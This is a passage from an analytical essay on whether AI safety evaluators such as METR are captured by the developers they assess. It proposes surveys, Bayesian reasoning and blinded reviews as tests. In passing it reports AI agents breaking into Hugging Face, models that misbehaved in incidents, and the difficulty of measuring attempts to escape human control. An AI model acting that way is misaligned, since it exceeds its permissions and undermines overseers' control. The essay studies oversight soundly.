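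Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence under its right to withhold non-public information. It told METR that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason if the information would help competitors, but outsiders can't judge whether it would. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

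Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could have vetoed the whole review. It didn't, and it redacted nothing. The three METR reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. For the November reports, METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. If METR hadn't had that right, the public might not have known how much of the evidence was missing.

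METR risked a lot by criticising a company whose consent it needs, but the criticism does not seem to have harmed METR. Five months after METR's unfavourable review of the February report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic may value honest criticism, or it may have found METR's criticism mild enough to tolerate.

METR's finding may not have hurt Anthropic much either. The company was about to go public, and some investors would have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. Amodei had also been warning since September that AI was accelerating AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the result was consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying, and that METR's team had not expected such a large acceleration. METR had moved closer to the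 developers' view of how fast AI was advancing, apparently because of what it saw inside Anthropic, but it used the same information to argue that the company had told the public too little.

Some of METR's staff went further in their own names. Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In a stock market filing that week, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it still didn't fully accept Cotra's reading. METR's reports may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic was evidently already close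 to making it.

Earlier changes are also hard to attribute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists several policy changes since the previous report, including a new threshold for automated research and new rules on redactions and review. METR had pressed the company on these subjects, but the list doesn't show that METR's criticism caused the changes.

Before the November reports appeared, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR had about 35 employees, Anthropic had thousands, and Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also found it strange to speak of regulatory capture, because METR had never been a regulator or, in Gyges's view, independent. The reports count against the claim that METR wasn't independent, since METR publicly disputed Anthropic's description of its own progress. But they don't refute Gyges's point about power,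 because METR could neither restore the redacted evidence nor make Anthropic slow down. Mowshowitz wants Congress, which can compel disclosure, to obtain the full report.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra raises a further problem with asking evaluators to verify developers' promises: companies don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator may therefore have little to offer except its own judgement, and that is when Kwak would expect friendship and prestige to have the most influence.

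### Resignations

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on the control of superhuman AI, resigned and said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Leaving involved some sacrifice, but within weeks he joined Anthropic, which was building the same technology, so his resignation was a criticism of OpenAI rather than of building advanced AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, took a larger risk. OpenAI's exit terms required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or else lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on the terms that May, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some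 severance agreements. McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone with safety concerns.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to stop suppressing criticism about risk, set up anonymous channels for concerns, and not retaliate against people who went public after those channels had failed. Several signed anonymously, which suggests that they expected retaliation for speaking openly. California's SB 53 later gave some of these employees legal protection as whistleblowers. The critics won better protection for speaking out, but the companies continued developing AI as before.

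Several people left AI developers in early 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter saying that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He made no specific accusation against the company and said he wanted to study poetry. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Her complaint was specific, but it was about how OpenAI made money from its models, not whether it should build them.

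Jacob Coxon challenged the developers much more directly when he resigned from Anthropic that September. He said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

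Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he was leaving the industry, which probably meant giving up a lot of future pay. Axios contrasts him with people who had resigned over safety earlier, particularly from Google, after years of work and who had presumably kept their shares.

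His case is limited evidence about safety researchers because he worked on pretraining, the stage that makes models capable, and not on safety. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei called for developers to slow down. He gave other reasons, and the election and the attack on Hugging Face were also putting pressure on the industry. But Coxon's post received more than 115 million views, which must have made it harder for the company to stay silent.

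### Critics who kept their jobs

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

Hubinger, who was in charge of the work, took less of a risk in giving his estimate than he would have at most companies, because warnings of extinction are part of Anthropic's public identity. Its share prospectus told investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks. His remark about the missing plan was more independent, although he drew no conclusion from it about whether Anthropic should continue. Stanciuc thinks that he and Coxon agreed about the pressure of competition and disagreed only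 about whether they could keep working under it.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised his employer over a narrower issue, its use of subpoenas. In October 2025 the general counsel of Encode, a small advocacy group that had supported SB 53, said that OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena. Achiam wrote that this didn't seem great, and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He kept a job at the company. Although he made the criticism openly, OpenAI could have given up the subpoenas without slowing its research.

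The largest staff statement expressed little dissent. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories warned that AI could advance faster than anyone can understand or control it, and that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates the request, because the statement says that the world may need the option to buy time but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

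Signing the statement probably carried little risk, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan had signed too. Their signatures also make the statement more likely to be useful, and two months later several chief executives endorsed a coordinated slowdown. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed some of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved. The incidents seem more likely than the statement to have caused this.

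### The Responsible Scaling Policy dispute

When Anthropic first published its scaling policy in 2023, the central promise was not to train more dangerous models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. Supporters saw this as the main difference between Anthropic and a company that only talked about safety. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. TIME reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

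Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping model training while its competitors continued. His argument follows from the belief that careful companies should stay at the frontier. It also means the old promise would not have held in the very circumstances where outsiders had expected it to matter.

Critics on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum complained that people had taken jobs at Anthropic, or defended it to others, partly because of that promise. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, was more measured. He told TIME the change suggested that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that, without fixed limits, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

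Most of these critics risked little beyond some friendships. Painter had more to lose, since METR depends on Anthropic for access, but he described the change as a symptom of a wider problem and did not accuse the company of breaking its word. The dispute concerned Anthropic's central interest, because the old promise was one of the few things that could have required it to stop. Anthropic did not restore the promise in any of the later policy changes it listed in its August report.

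In its new policy, Anthropic gave up a limit on its own conduct but committed to regular Risk Reports and, in some cases, outside review of them. These commitments made it easier for outsiders to criticise how Anthropic used the extra freedom. METR's criticisms in May and November were reviews of those reports.

### The split of November 2026

By the time Anthropic listed its shares, some of its former allies had broken with it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

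Adler co-founded Guidelight, which Bak-Coleman used as an example of the close ties between AI companies and those who assess them. Despite the career histories that made Guidelight look compromised, Adler made an accusation about as severe as any in the field. Still, he had worked for one of Anthropic's rivals, and his remark about other researchers is hearsay. Nobody has counted how many share that view.

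On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and demanded a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful ones. The protest directly opposed the company's plans but had no visible effect on them. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision and had sought to create a race to the top on safety. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

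Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2021, mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to several former employees, although personal conflicts also played a part. They were willing to oppose their employer, but they then founded a company that now competes with it, which shows that dissent from one developer can lead to more AI development.

### Those who reject building altogether

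The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and PauseAI object to developers trying to build superhuman AI at all. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe and that governments should stop every company from building it. They compare the developers' plans for alignment to alchemy, where clever and sincere people had ambitions far beyond their understanding.

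In a 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that many researchers at AI companies expected a catastrophe and said so more readily in private than in public, but believed that others would continue even if they quit. Three years later Coxon, an insider, gave almost the same description.

Other opponents of building are harsher about Anthropic's founders. They point out that Dario Amodei co-led the team behind OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that four of the seven founders helped write the 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably with size. In 2019 Amodei argued that OpenAI should enlarge its models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, to allow time to make them safe. These critics believe that researchers who join a developer to make it safer have repeatedly helped to speed up the race. The founders answer that someone else would soon have built the same models. It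 is difficult to show who is right. Google had invented the underlying technique, but did not hurry to exploit it until ChatGPT appeared.

In August 2025 PauseAI's British branch also organised a letter in which 60 members of the UK parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety pledge. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published no detailed account of the model's safety testing for more than a month. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

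These groups oppose what the developers most want to do, but they have few ties to lose, since they neither expect jobs at the companies nor need to test the companies' models. Their opposition is therefore little evidence of whether ties soften judgement, except when compared with the views of people who have access. The people who want to stop AI development altogether are mostly outside the companies, while those with access mostly ask for better evidence, stronger safeguards or a slower pace. But people who think AI development is indefensible are unlikely to seek a developer's cooperation anyway.

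### Criticising a rival

Some of the sharpest public criticism by developers' staff has been of other developers. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's company, released its Grok 4 model without publishing an account of its safety testing. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the failure to publish an account reckless.

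xAI published a document about Grok 4's safety the next month, so the criticism may have done some good. But it cost the two researchers very little. Their own companies already published such documents, and could only gain if customers came to see xAI as reckless. A captured researcher could have said the same things. Barak acknowledged the difficulty by saying that he had been reluctant to comment on a competitor. Marks also admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, which was a more independent remark than anything he said about xAI.

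This objection has limits, because criticism of a rival can be correct, and a researcher who holds xAI to a standard gives others grounds to hold her own employer to it. Google broke much the same norm when it took more than a month to publish its testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and researchers who had stayed silent about that would have found it awkward to condemn xAI. The useful comparison is between how a researcher responds to a rival and how she responds when a friend's company does the same thing.

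### Do the people who stay agree?

Coxon, Kokotajlo, Leike and Adler all made their strongest criticisms as they left or afterwards. If the most critical people leave, those who remain will, as a group, agree with the company more and more, even if none of them changes their mind. Similarly, Makkai and Braithwaite found that the toughest Australian nursing-home inspectors were more likely to quit. An AI developer can lose its internal critics this way without intending to. A highly publicised resignation shows that the person who left was independent, but the company then has one fewer independent employee.

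Hubinger and Achiam are exceptions to the pattern, since both criticised their employers while still working for them, but neither asked his company to stop. Employees may also object privately, and the public would seldom hear about it. Silence from those who stay doesn't necessarily mean they agree, just as silence from those who left didn't when OpenAI could threaten their shares.

Defenders of the field can reply that a captured group would not publicly criticize developers against its own interests as often as safety researchers do. This is a strong reply to the claim that developers have won over safety researchers in general. Bank regulators before 2008 had no equivalent of an executive who publicly agreed with a colleague's resignation letter, or of an evaluator that corrected a developer's figures while working in that developer's offices.

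The record of opposition is a weaker defence of any particular person or organisation. Of the thousands of people at the companies, only a few critics knowingly gave up a lot of money, and Coxon was not a safety researcher. METR took a real risk with its access, but the evidence so far suggests it has not had to choose between keeping that access and publishing a conclusion that Anthropic could not accept.

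## What observations would tell capture from convergence?

If METR agrees with Anthropic that a new model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, METR's staff may have trusted their friends at the company, or they may have reached the same conclusion from the same test results. The published report could be identical in either case. Telling the two apart requires observations that would differ depending on the cause, and scholars who study ordinary regulators have had little success finding them.

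### Why agreement proves little

Much of the research on capture shows that an agency did what an industry wanted. Carpenter (2013) objects in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that such a correlation can have innocent explanations. The agency may be representing people who want what the industry wants, it may have sensible reasons for treating some firms differently, or the public and the industry may happen to share an interest.

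Stigler encouraged the habit by arguing that scholars should infer a law's real purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's reply that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. Safety reports also have winners whatever the evaluator's motives, because a mild report helps the developer and a harsh one helps its rivals.

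Carpenter and Moss compare the usual evidence for capture to neighbours having heard a murder victim argue with his son a few days before the killing. The police should talk to the son, but the argument alone wouldn't justify convicting him. Shared houses, friends and funders are likewise a good reason to look closely at an evaluator's work, but far from enough to condemn it.

In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, a case of convergence that was long mistaken for capture. Scholars commonly blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors, but Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that there is essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision as a way to keep costs down and protect the quality of existing broadcasts,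 so the stations had little need to apply pressure.

Moss and Carpenter also describe the political scientist Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries, where regulators need specialised information that only companies have. The regulators' decisions may seem to favour the industry even when they are pursuing the public interest, and may be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it alone. Similarly, an evaluator who changes her mind inside a developer's offices could still be pursuing the public interest, even if her new view seems to favour the developer.

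In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese writes that a critic alleging capture would have to prove that the industry influenced the decision, that the industry gained, and that the public lost.

Anyone can observe lobbying, but to show that it influenced officials, a critic has to estimate what they would have done without it. It can also be unclear whether the industry gained or the public lost. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to weaken a rule, so that it costs companies billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The companies are better off than under the strict rule but worse off than with no rule. The public may not have lost anything if the strict rule would have cost far more than it was worth. Similarly, a developer that persuades an evaluator to drop a mistaken claim has influenced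 the report and gained from it, but has also made it more accurate.

In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) recalls that the hard part of writing his paper on cultural capture was distinguishing it from "plain old ideology", in which regulators simply act on their views about the world. In the resulting chapter, he says that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined an outcome, because there are always several explanations for why someone holds a belief. He later added that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning they have more than enough causes, and that data on, say, how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children are hard to find.

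Kwak still thinks it would be a mistake to ignore cultural capture just because it is hard to test, since an agency that guards only against bribery has no protection from anything else. Psychologists and economists can separate people's motives with experiments, but he thought such experiments were unlikely to be practical for regulatory policy. They are much more practical for AI safety. Nobody can ask an agency to adopt the same rule twice under different conditions, but an evaluator already spends much of her time reading evidence and writing down her conclusions, and she could do the same in an experiment.

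People who allege capture can't settle whether it happened, because they usually have a stake in the answer. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and asked the interest groups involved whether they considered the process captured. Groups that took part in the same process disagreed, even though Yackee gave them all the same definition. Groups that didn't get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured. She suggests that some may use the word to discredit a rule they dislike.

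Her result doesn't show which side was wrong. If a drug company really had captured a rule, the patients' groups that lost would say so and the company would deny it, producing the same pattern. It is safer to discount denials as much as accusations. After failing to get a grant, PauseAI US alleged that Coefficient Giving served Anthropic's interests, and David Sacks accused Anthropic of capture while states were passing laws he opposed. But an evaluator with a large grant and good access to developers has just as much reason to think the system works well.

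### An invented example

A comparison between people who form ties to AI developers and similar people who don't can rule out some innocent explanations. The figures in this example are invented.

A survey asks safety researchers whether voluntary company frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are an adequate way to manage AI risks for now. Among those who then take jobs at developers, 60 per cent say yes before they join and 80 per cent say yes two years later. A critic who saw only these figures might blame the jobs for the whole rise of 20 percentage points.

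The survey also follows similar researchers who never joined a developer. Their support also starts at 60 per cent, but it rises to 72 per cent. Something evidently raised support by 12 points among people who had no such job. The frameworks may have improved, or new research may have made them look more useful. That leaves 8 points that the jobs might explain:

(80 − 60) − (72 − 60) = 8

Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that the people who joined would also have moved by 12 points if they had stayed outside. This may be false, because someone who is already warming to a company is more likely to apply for a job there, and might have kept warming to it anyway. In that case, the 8-point estimate is too high. It could also be too low if the researchers who stayed outside live with people who work at developers, since friendship may then have caused some of their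 12-point rise.

Even if the jobs caused all 8 points, the researchers could have been swayed by new friends, by a salary and shares, or by facts they learned inside. Comparing them with two other groups would help separate these causes. Contractors who work alongside a developer's staff but own no shares have the friendships without most of the money, while outsiders who read the same confidential documents at home, under a confidentiality agreement, learn the facts without gaining the friends or the money.

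The field's small size is another difficulty. With 100 researchers in each group, the margin of error on the 8-point gap would be about 12 points either way, so the gap could easily be due to chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, the survey would need about 440 people in each group, roughly as many as the MATS fellowship trained in four years.

### How much is one public criticism worth?

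Critics and defenders of the field often argue about single events, such as METR's public correction of Anthropic in November 2026. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much one event should change an observer's view. These figures are also invented.

Take an evaluator who generally thinks well of a developer. An observer considers capture and convergence equally likely explanations, so each starts at 0.5. The evaluator then criticises the developer in public. Suppose the chance of this was 0.2 if the evaluator was captured and 0.5 if it wasn't. The second figure is no higher because even an independent evaluator may find nothing worth criticising. The probability of capture is now:

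(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.29

One criticism therefore lowers the probability of capture substantially, from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent, but does not settle the question. An observer who started at 80 per cent would end at about 62 per cent and would still think capture was the more likely explanation.

Silence is weaker evidence on these figures. A captured evaluator would stay silent with probability 0.8 and an independent one with probability 0.5, so silence would raise the probability of capture from 50 to about 62 per cent.

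How much a criticism changes the probability of capture depends on the ratio between the chance that a captured researcher would make it and the chance that an independent one would. A criticism that carries no risk for the speaker is weak evidence. If captured and independent researchers are equally likely to attack a rival company, such an attack leaves the probability of capture at 50 per cent. A risky criticism is much stronger evidence. If a captured researcher has a 0.05 probability of making it and an independent one has a 0.3 probability, the probability of capture falls from 50 to about 14 per cent. Two of the milder criticisms would have the same effect, but only if they were independent of each other. An evaluator that has seen a developer tolerate one complaint will find the next one easier to make, so the second should count for less.

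Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the starting figure is especially open to dispute. *Cultural Capture Among Regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) holds that the threat of capture in established democracies usually comes less from bribery than from subtle social processes. That is a reason to look beyond money, but it doesn't show how often agreement between friends results from capture. The calculation also treats capture and convergence as alternatives, when an evaluator may have agreed with a developer for good reasons and then gone a little easier on it because of friendship.

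### Before and after a job or a grant

The comparison in the invented example requires recording researchers' opinions before they have ties to a developer. If ties change judgement, researchers who form them should move towards the developer's position, and move further than people who held the same views but formed no ties. If the agreement is convergence, they should have agreed with the developer before forming ties, and should change their views afterwards only as much as everyone else.

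Hardly any of these data exist. Joe Carlsmith's statement of his disagreements with Anthropic is a useful baseline, but for only one person. MATS already surveys its alumni about their careers and what they gained from the programme. It could also ask each new cohort ten questions about developers' conduct and repeat them every year, which would cost very little and produce results within two or three years. Inside information would still be the main confounder, because researchers also gain it when they join a developer.

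Grants allow a fairer comparison than jobs. Grantmakers usually rank their applicants, and those who just missed a grant probably differ little from those who just got one. If the two groups held similar views when they applied but diverged later, selection would be an unlikely explanation. A grantmaker already has the rankings and applications, so it would only need to survey both groups later. However, it would be investigating its own influence, and rejected applicants might resent it for reasons unrelated to capture.

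Some fellows would presumably be equally happy with a mentor at Google DeepMind or one at METR. Fellowships could do better still by assigning these fellows at random, as the Swiss army assigned its trainees to platoons. Any later difference in how the two groups judged DeepMind would then have to come from the placement, whether through friendship, the hope of a job or something they learned there, rather than from what they believed when they applied.

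### After people leave

Departures reveal more about the influence of money than of friends. An employee who held back because of her shares should speak more freely once she has sold them. An employee whose friends shaped her opinions might not change at all, since Kwak thinks beliefs acquired this way are hard to undo, and neither would someone who had sincerely agreed with the company all along. An unchanged opinion therefore can't be used to distinguish cultural capture from convergence, but a sudden change soon after a sale would suggest the influence of money.

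The people who leave are also an unusual group. Jacob Coxon and others resigned because they had doubts, so their criticisms are weak evidence of what their former colleagues would say if they left too. Departures unrelated to opinions, such as those caused by the end of a fixed-term contract or a partner's move abroad, would be more informative.

Many of Anthropic's employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, which offers a rare chance to test whether money affects their opinions. In the weeks before and after that date, they will have much the same friends, colleagues and knowledge of the company. If those who sell become noticeably more critical while those who keep their shares don't, money is the most likely reason. The same logic made the study of the SEC's lawyers persuasive. Anyone who wants to run this test has to start recording employees' opinions now. The result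 would still be uncertain, since some will have sold because they had already lost faith in the company, and all of them will still depend on it for a salary.

### A friend's company and its rivals

A captured researcher would excuse conduct at a company where her friends work that she condemns at another, while a researcher who merely shares the company's beliefs would hold every developer to the same standard. Because a company that publishes more about its models may deserve gentler treatment, the comparison has to involve companies that did much the same thing. xAI's failure to publish its safety testing for Grok 4 and Google's long delay in publishing its testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro are close to a matched pair.

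Comparing researchers with opposite loyalties would help more. Suppose both companies commit the same fault, and researchers with friends at Anthropic judge Anthropic leniently and OpenAI harshly, while those with friends at OpenAI do the reverse. A real difference between the companies could explain either pattern but not both. Each group might still have inside information that excuses its friends' company, though it would be odd if such information always favoured the friends.

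The statements needed for this test are public, since researchers often argue on forums and social media. Scoring them would be laborious, because several readers would have to rate the harshness of each statement without knowing who made it or which company it was about. Those readers might disagree as often as the AI Accountability Lab's readers did.

Published statements may also be the wrong thing to study. Engstrom suggests that scholars may have been looking for capture in the wrong place. He worries more about small decisions that outsiders rarely see, such as whether to bring a case, than about formal rules, which American agencies have to make in public. An evaluator knows that critics will read its published conclusion, so leniency is more likely to affect which tests it drops for lack of time, or which sentences it softens after the developer comments on a draft. The evaluator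 could keep its drafts and let an outsider with no ties to the developer compare them. The developer would have to agree, because the drafts may contain confidential material.

### How researchers respond to bad news

A developer's friends and critics usually still disagree after bad news about it comes out. This doesn't show that either side is ignoring the evidence, because people who start with different opinions can give the same evidence equal weight and still disagree.

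For example, an outsider might think there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer's safeguards are adequate, while a researcher with friends at the company puts it at 80 per cent. Then an incident occurs that was twice as likely if the safeguards were inadequate as if they were adequate. By Bayes' rule, the outsider's estimate should fall to about 33 per cent and the researcher's to about 67 per cent. The two estimates should still be far apart, but if the researcher stays at 80 per cent, she is giving the incident no weight.

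A test for capture should therefore measure how much researchers' views change in response to both good and bad news about the developer. Captured researchers would respond strongly to favourable news and weakly to unfavourable news, while researchers who had merely converged with the developer would respond to both in proportion to the evidence. Inside information could again explain a weak response to bad news, because a friend at the company may have explained why the incident was less serious than it looked. To limit such explanations after the fact, the survey could ask people beforehand what they expect to happen and what would change their minds.

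Several events in 2026 would have suited this test. Anthropic dropped its central safety promise in February, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, and METR disputed Anthropic's account of its own progress in November. Nobody seems to have questioned the same researchers before and after any of these events. A standing panel of a few hundred researchers, surveyed every three months, would provide that comparison for the next such event.

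### Predictions about funding

The forum post describing the funding loop between Anthropic's employees and the organisations that evaluate the company made predictions that anyone can check in March 2031. If the author's worry is justified, money from Anthropic shares will by then supply more than 40 per cent of the funding of AI safety non-profits, and organisations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI will have grown more slowly than average. METR's budget will also have grown more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

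The author also says the worry would be proved wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and organisations produced findings that led to binding constraints on Anthropic. Few people who allege capture make such predictions. The author presents them as rough indications rather than clean tests, but even as rough indications they would be weak evidence for or against capture.

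The 40 per cent prediction measures how much influence Anthropic's shareholders could have, not whether anyone's judgement has changed. Whether it comes true also depends largely on Anthropic's share price. The author had no figure for the current share of funding, so nobody can say how large a change the prediction implies. It is unclear whether the prediction covers gifts from former employees, or from the non-profit that now holds Dustin Moskovitz's stake. The two thresholds also overlap. If 42 per cent of the money came from Anthropic shares and 55 per cent from outside the industry, the author's first prediction would come true, but half of the condition for being wrong would also be met.

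Slow growth among groups that want binding limits would be more informative, but donors may decline to fund such groups because they think the limits are unwise or the groups are badly run. Anthropic says governments should be able to block dangerous models, so the prediction would have to be about limits that Anthropic opposes. Growth rates can also mislead. A campaign group whose funding grows from $1 million to $3 million has tripled in size but gained far less money than an evaluator whose funding grows from $20 million to $40 million.

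The prediction about METR is the weakest, because METR refuses donations from developers' employees. If those employees become the field's main donors, METR's independence will probably make it grow more slowly than evaluators that accept their money. The faster-growing evaluators might be captured, or they might just be less strict about donations.

The prediction is also too hard to prove wrong. Evaluators could publish damning findings about Anthropic every month without any binding constraint following, because legislators decide whether to impose one. A better prediction would be about what evaluators publish. For instance, if donations make evaluators more lenient, those that start taking money from Anthropic's employees should become less likely to publish findings that embarrass Anthropic, compared with their own earlier record and with evaluators that take none. Transluce discloses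 its donors, but not every evaluator does, so the data for this test would be incomplete.

### Measuring identification

In a few minutes, an AI evaluator could rate a reworded version of the six statements in Veltrop and de Haan's Dutch survey, including one about whether she says "we" when talking about Anthropic.

Their survey did not measure leniency, but another study of supervisors at two Dutch agencies did. Veltrop et al. combined a survey with an experiment and found that supervisors who identified with the financial sector were more lenient. Experience in the sector made supervisors more lenient indirectly, by making them identify with it, and this effect was weaker among those with a strong professional identity. This is the closest existing evidence for the identity part of Kwak's theory, because it links identification with an industry to how people supervise it.

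No one appears to have given such a scale to AI evaluators. A high score alone would prove little. An evaluator may say "we" about Anthropic because she already shared its beliefs, which is convergence, or she may guard her answers because she knows the purpose of the questions. The scale becomes useful when the investigator can also see how the same person judges evidence. Cultural capture would make high scorers more lenient towards the company they identify with. If agreement came only from shared beliefs and evidence, scores would not predict leniency among people with the same beliefs about AI.

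### Reviews with the developer's name hidden

The easiest and most informative test is to change the developer's name on a safety report and see whether reviewers' verdicts change. An investigator would take short passages from developers' published reports, each presenting evidence and a conclusion. For example, a passage might cite a survey of a company's staff to argue that AI has not greatly accelerated the company's research. The investigator would remove model names and other clues to the source, then attach the name of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or no name, at random. Each reviewer would see each passage once and rate how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

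If friendship or admiration affects the judgement of reviewers with close ties to a company, they should rate the same passage higher when it carries that company's name. If they agree with the company only because of shared beliefs or evidence, its name should matter no more to them than to other reviewers. This is very close to the comparison needed to test Kwak's theory, in which the same argument comes from different people. Researchers can rarely make that comparison with officials.

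A company's name can also be informative, because some developers may have earned more trust than others. Ratings from reviewers without ties would show how much this matters. Suppose these reviewers rate passages half a point higher out of ten when Anthropic's name is attached, while reviewers with close friends at Anthropic rate them a point and a half higher. The half point may reflect a deserved reputation, but the extra point is harder to defend. A friend might still know that Anthropic conducts its surveys carefully, so some of the passages should come from fictional reports, which no reviewer could have inside information about.

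To separate the effect of friendship from that of money, the investigator would ask reviewers about shares, funding and job applications as well as friends, and add the identification scale at the end. METR's staff would be especially useful participants because some have friends at developers, but METR takes no donations from those companies or their employees. Access could still be a motive, though it should matter less in an anonymous exercise that no developer will see.

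Unlike most research on this subject, the test needs no developer's permission. It would take an online questionnaire and perhaps an hour of each reviewer's time, and the results could be ready within months. Because every reviewer would rate several passages, it would also need fewer people than the survey in the invented example. Its greatest advantage is random assignment, because if the same passage got higher ratings under a friend's name, neither the reviewers' prior beliefs nor the evidence in front of them could explain the difference.

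A null result would be less conclusive than a positive one. People may be scrupulous in a short exercise they know is a study, but less so after three weeks in a company's offices, when they have to negotiate the wording of a report with people they like. A positive result would describe the average reviewer but not show that any particular assessment had been too lenient.

It would also matter who ran the test. Carpenter complained in ProMarket that there are no agreed warning signs of capture and few people who could check for them without bias, since even universities increasingly depend on companies and governments for support. In AI safety, the obvious funders of such a study are the grantmakers whose influence it would examine. To get around this, a critic of the evaluators, such as Joe Bak-Coleman, could design the study with an evaluator. They could choose the passages together and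 publish their method of analysis before anyone saw the results.
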